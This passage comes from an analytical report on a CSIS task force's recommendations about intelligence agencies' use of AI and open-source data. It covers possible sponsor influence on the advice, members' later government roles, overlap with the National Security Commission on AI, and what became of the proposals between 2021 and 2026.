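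Existing privacy rules are designed for an officer searching for a particular target, but open-source tools scan very large data sets that may contain information about Americans. In Recommendation 100, the task force asked the ODNI's civil liberties office to lead a review that would find ways for the agencies to use such data, identify rules that need updating and respect individual rights. The review's first aim was access, and the task force proposed no specific safeguard, such as a limit on how long an agency may keep the data.

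### Did the sponsors shape the advice?

The four sponsors sold technology, data or consulting to the government, and the task force urged the government to buy more of these, and faster. It recommended favouring commercial AI (recommendation 9), speeding up contracts (48) and running a trial of renting software as a service (49). According to CSIS, the sponsors also paid for the launch event. Booz Allen Hamilton promotes CSIS's report on its website as "practical advice" for the agencies. Another think tank, the Quincy Institute, argues that special-interest funding can lead researchers to censor themselves and can filter which views reach the public, both of which can happen without any request from a sponsor.

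The chapter on uses of technology also draws much of its evidence from companies that sell technology. Of its 43 endnotes, 18 cite interviews with unnamed technology companies, and three more cite the blog of Primer AI, which sells language software and briefed the task force.

CSIS formally replies that it takes no policy positions and that the views in the report are solely those of its authors. In *Ethics & Accountability*, it adds that it does not represent outside interests or lobby for them, and that it has strict rules on conflicts of interest. In *Financial Information*, it promises to disclose project funding on each publication, and it did so here. These general policies do not show whether the sponsors saw drafts or suggested companies to interview. CSIS also states that each of its commissions has a Republican and a Democratic co-chair. If that rule also applies to task forces,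 this one no longer met it after Haines left.

The members' experience is stronger evidence against contractor influence. Former agency heads already knew that buying software took too long, and the House subcommittee and the National Academies agreed with them. The task force also gave advice that would not help vendors sell their products. It warned that commercial AI could be biased, opaque and insecure, and that the agencies should first ask why they need AI at all. It recommended work with universities and national laboratories, and it did not propose handing open-source intelligence to private companies, a step that would have benefited data vendors.

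The objection therefore does little to weaken the complaint about slow purchasing, but it casts more doubt on the finding that useful technology was already plentiful, because much of the evidence came from companies describing what their products could do.

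## What became of the recommendations, 2021 to 2026

The task force addressed its priorities to the incoming DNI, who was Haines, its former co-chair. The Senate confirmed her on 20 January 2021, six days after CSIS presented the final report online, and she held the post until January 2025. This gave the report an unusually good chance of influence, but Haines had left the project before the task force settled on any recommendations, so she had no obligation to treat them as her own.

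### Members in government

Hicks was deputy secretary of defense from February 2021 to January 2025. Matheny went to the White House, where he held three titles at once, all concerned with technology and national security, according to CSET, the Georgetown centre he had founded. He left in July 2022 to run the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation (*Jason Matheny Biography*, 2023). Carlin returned to the Justice Department, first as acting deputy attorney general and then as the senior aide to the confirmed deputy, though little in the final report concerned that department.

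CSIS's *Brian Katz* credits Katz with writing the final report. He then took jobs closer to its subject, advising the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security in 2021–22 and its under secretary for research and engineering in 2023. He has also served as a Navy reservist at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. There he has worked on partnerships between technology companies and the intelligence agencies.

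These posts let members act on the report, but they don't show that anyone did. CSIS and the Biden administration drew on the same small group of experienced people. A former head of the intelligence community's research agency would probably have argued in the White House for more research money whether or not he had served on the task force. Better evidence would be an official document that cites the report, an official who credits it, or a measure so unusual that it could hardly have come from anywhere else.

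Haines's public statements show some agreement with the task force, but they do not show that its report influenced her. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Responses to Questions for the Record* (2021), Senator Marco Rubio asked her where the agencies needed more capacity on China, and she said she would expand efforts to fill posts that require Mandarin. Recommendation 6 had called for a review of the Chinese-language skills of counterintelligence officers, but the idea is an obvious one, and Rubio had raised the subject.

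When another senator asked about her former consulting clients, Haines mentioned helping to write a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy on how the Pentagon should test AI. This appears to be the WestExec paper that the task force cited in support of its red-teaming centre. If so, the documented influence is that of Haines on the task force.

Three years later, Haines spoke at CSIS's *Global Security Forum 2024* (2024) of how much "we rely on the expertise, on the papers" of the think tank. She was praising CSIS as a whole, as its guest, and the CSIS programme director who introduced her had once worked for her.

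### The National Security Commission on AI

The task force had a much more powerful counterpart in the National Security Commission on AI. Congress created the commission through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 and made up to $10 million of that year's Pentagon budget available to it. Leaders of congressional committees, including both intelligence committees, chose 12 of its 15 members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission.

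CSIS's task force started with 14 members, almost as many as the commission, but it had no legal standing and relied on its four sponsors for money. The commission had a legal duty to report to the president and Congress. Its final report, published in March 2021, included draft legislation that a member of Congress could copy into a bill, while the task force offered most of its recommendations in a sentence or two.

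The commission and the CSIS task force gave much the same advice on intelligence. The commission also wanted the ODNI's director of science and technology to become the intelligence community's chief technology officer, and it asked Congress for long-term funding for intelligence technology. It urged the agencies to give more priority to foreign science and technology and to apply AI to open sources. If officials later did any of these things, they were at least as likely to be following the commission's advice as CSIS's.

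Matheny sat on both the task force and the commission. Congress had appointed him to the commission in 2018, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. He may have carried ideas between them, but the task force also openly used the commission's published work. It took one of its definitions of AI from the commission's interim report. Recommendation 34, on hiring graduates of a proposed digital service academy, builds on a commission proposal. Recommendation 52, for a joint Pentagon and intelligence steering committee on emerging technology, credits the commission.

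Congress had already acted on part of that last idea. The defence authorisation act that became law on 1 January 2021 allowed the secretary of defense to set up a steering committee on emerging technology. The task force published its version two weeks later, so its report can't have led to the provision.

After the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded SCSP to continue its work. Three members of the CSIS task force, Allen, Cardillo and Zegart, were among the senior advisers to SCSP's intelligence project in 2024. SCSP's reports are therefore a useful record of which ideas from 2021 still seemed unfinished to people who had backed them. The reports also argue for reform, so SCSP has reason to stress what remains to be done.

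### The fate of the main proposals

No known official source credits the task force with any of the measures below. For each recommendation, either the government did something similar without any known link to the task force, or the proposal failed. Officials may still have used the report, because intelligence directives are often secret and officials rarely say where an idea came from.

| Recommendation | Later development | Outcome |
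|---|---|---|
| One leader for open-source work (26) | The ODNI appointed an open-source executive | Similar measure, no known link |
| Chief technology officer for all agencies (79) | The CIA appointed one for itself | Similar in part, no known link |
| Innovation board (58) | SCSP still wanted an equivalent in January 2025 | Not adopted by then |
| Technology Investment Fund (80) | No sign of the fund as proposed | Apparently not adopted |
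| Higher priority for foreign technology (5) | New offices at the CIA and the ODNI | Similar in part, no known link |
| Commercial AI for analysts (9) | Wide use of a tool built by the CIA | Similar measure, no known link |
| Standards for explaining AI in assessments (101) | A federal rule in 2024, in doubt since 2025 | Similar measure, no known link |
| Prediction-market forecasts in joint assessments (13) | The market had lost its funding in 2020 | Not adopted |

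#### Open-source intelligence

Leadership was the area where the government came closest to following the task force's advice. The ODNI created the post of open-source executive for the whole intelligence community, and in March 2024 it and the CIA published a joint open-source strategy. This is close to what Recommendation 26 described.

The harder question of where open-source work should sit remained unresolved, and the main open-source centre stayed in the CIA, where none of the commissioners had wanted it. The task force had asked only for a study, so this does not in itself mean that officials ignored its advice. In January 2025, SCSP's *Memos to the President* urged the incoming Trump administration to transfer the centre to the DNI, rename it the National Open Source Center and add at least 100 staff. This was one of the three options on which the task force had failed to agree.

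Calls for an effective open-source organisation were also much older than the task force. *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, published by the think tank SCSP in 2022, traced them back to the Cold War. A presidential commission complained in 2005 that the agencies had no body to collect and process the mass of open material and make it available to analysts. Meanwhile, individual agencies made their own arrangements, which gives each of them something to lose from a merger. The State Department's intelligence bureau, for example, was planning an open-source coordination office in 2022.

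#### Leadership and money

William Burns, the CIA's director from 2021 to 2025, appointed the agency's first chief technology officer. The task force had wanted someone with authority across all the agencies, which an officer inside the CIA does not have. The ODNI's chief AI officer did work across the agencies, but his job covered only AI.

In its 2025 memo, SCSP called for a council of experts from industry and universities that would meet regularly to advise intelligence leaders on technology. This nearly matches the board the task force had proposed four years earlier, which suggests that no such board existed. SCSP also proposed a National Intelligence Capital Office to attract private money that would help companies with proven products reach the market. The task force's investment fund would instead have spent public money on tools that private investors have little interest in.

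Purchasing was held back less by a lack of legal powers than by the agencies' reluctance to use them. Congress had allowed the agencies to make "other transactions", which are agreements outside the normal contracting rules, but in 2025 SCSP was still urging senior officials to make full use of them. SCSP called "self-imposed red tape" the biggest impediment to faster use of AI. The task force had made the same complaint in Recommendation 48. SCSP's agreement lends some support to that diagnosis, but also suggests that the task force's remedy had not worked or had not been tried.

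The ODNI has since become a weaker base for these plans. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, announced a reorganisation that would cut the office by more than 40%, and a further staff cut followed in July 2026. The task force had recommended putting the board, the fund, the technology chief and the innovation initiative in or under the ODNI. A smaller office could still run any one of them, but it has less influence when a larger agency objects.

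#### Foreign science and technology

In 2021, CIA Director William Burns created a centre for technology and transnational threats, and another for China. The ODNI later set up an Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology. These changes fit the task force's view that foreign technology should be a core subject.

New offices do not necessarily lead to more collection, however. In January 2025, SCSP judged that most collection and analysis still went to traditional security threats, and asked for some technology issues to be moved into the top two tiers of the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. It also asked for yearly "net assessments" comparing American and foreign capabilities, as the task force had (81). The full list of priorities is secret, so the best public evidence is the judgment of SCSP, whose staff and advisers include former intelligence officials.

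#### AI for analysts

In 2022, SCSP found "pockets of technological excellence" in an intelligence community that still relied mainly on manual work, and said the agencies had implemented their AI strategies unevenly. It proposed that agencies form teams of open-source analysts with AI tools and compare their findings with classified reports. This proposal resembles the task force's "red cell" (10) but usefully adds the comparison. SCSP also warned that such trials could end without changing anything, as an earlier experiment, Open Source Works, had done.

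Chatbots then changed the situation far more than either think tank had. By 2024, thousands of analysts across the agencies were using Osiris, a generative AI program that the CIA had developed to summarise open-source material and answer questions about it. Osiris is close to the automatic sorting and summarising that the task force had wanted in Recommendation 9, although the task force had advised buying finished commercial products. The agencies took up these tools after ChatGPT had shown what language models could do, and would very likely have done so without the task force.

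Even so, SCSP wrote in January 2025 that American agencies were adopting AI too slowly and losing ground to counterparts in China, Israel and elsewhere. SCSP gave no measurements, and neither had the task force.

Rules on the use of AI also moved towards the task force's position for a time. The task force had recommended common standards for how analysts explain AI's part in their work (Recommendation 101). President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 pushed the agencies to adopt AI. Among other limits, an accompanying framework barred them from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without a clear warning to the reader. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and ordered a review of policies made under it. His order did not itself cancel the memorandum, but it left the rule on warnings with much weaker backing.

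#### The prediction market

Recommendation 13 had failed before CSIS published it, because the prediction market had already lost its funding. The agencies could now get such forecasts more cheaply from AI, but analysts could ignore them as easily as they had largely ignored accurate probabilities produced by people.

### How people received the report

The clearest public praise came in a 2023 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Its author called the report "remarkable" and repeated its finding that a culture resistant to change was blocking progress. The author also listed recent signs of improvement, including Burns's technology centre, the CIA's chief technology officer and the agencies' move to using several cloud providers, but did not say that the report caused any of them.

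The author was also a senior adviser to Palantir, one of the companies that had briefed the task force, and proposed that the agencies use AI to help declassify their huge stores of old documents. Haines had already announced progress on trials of this in January 2023. A data analysis company could expect to gain from such a programme, so the praise is evidence that the report found readers in the industry, but only weak evidence of what working officers thought of it. The two other public notices came from organisations with even closer ties to the task force, Booz Allen Hamilton, which was a sponsor, and Slick's institute at the University of Texas.

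A 2024 SCSP review of the history of intelligence reform helps explain why the report did not achieve more. It found that past reforms had been driven by a major intelligence failure, a foreign policy crisis, pressure from Congress, or new leadership in the White House or the agencies. The task force had no intelligence failure to point to, and the pandemic, which it used to argue for remote and unclassified work, was not a foreign policy crisis. In Congress, the task force was competing with a commission that members had created themselves.

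That left new leadership, and the task force was lucky in this respect in 2021. Burns used his first year to reorganise the CIA, which a director can do largely on his own authority. Haines had less power over the agencies she coordinated, and many of the task force's larger proposals needed their cooperation or new money from Congress. The leaders who took over in 2025 also wanted to change the intelligence community, but they began by shrinking the office the task force had hoped to strengthen.
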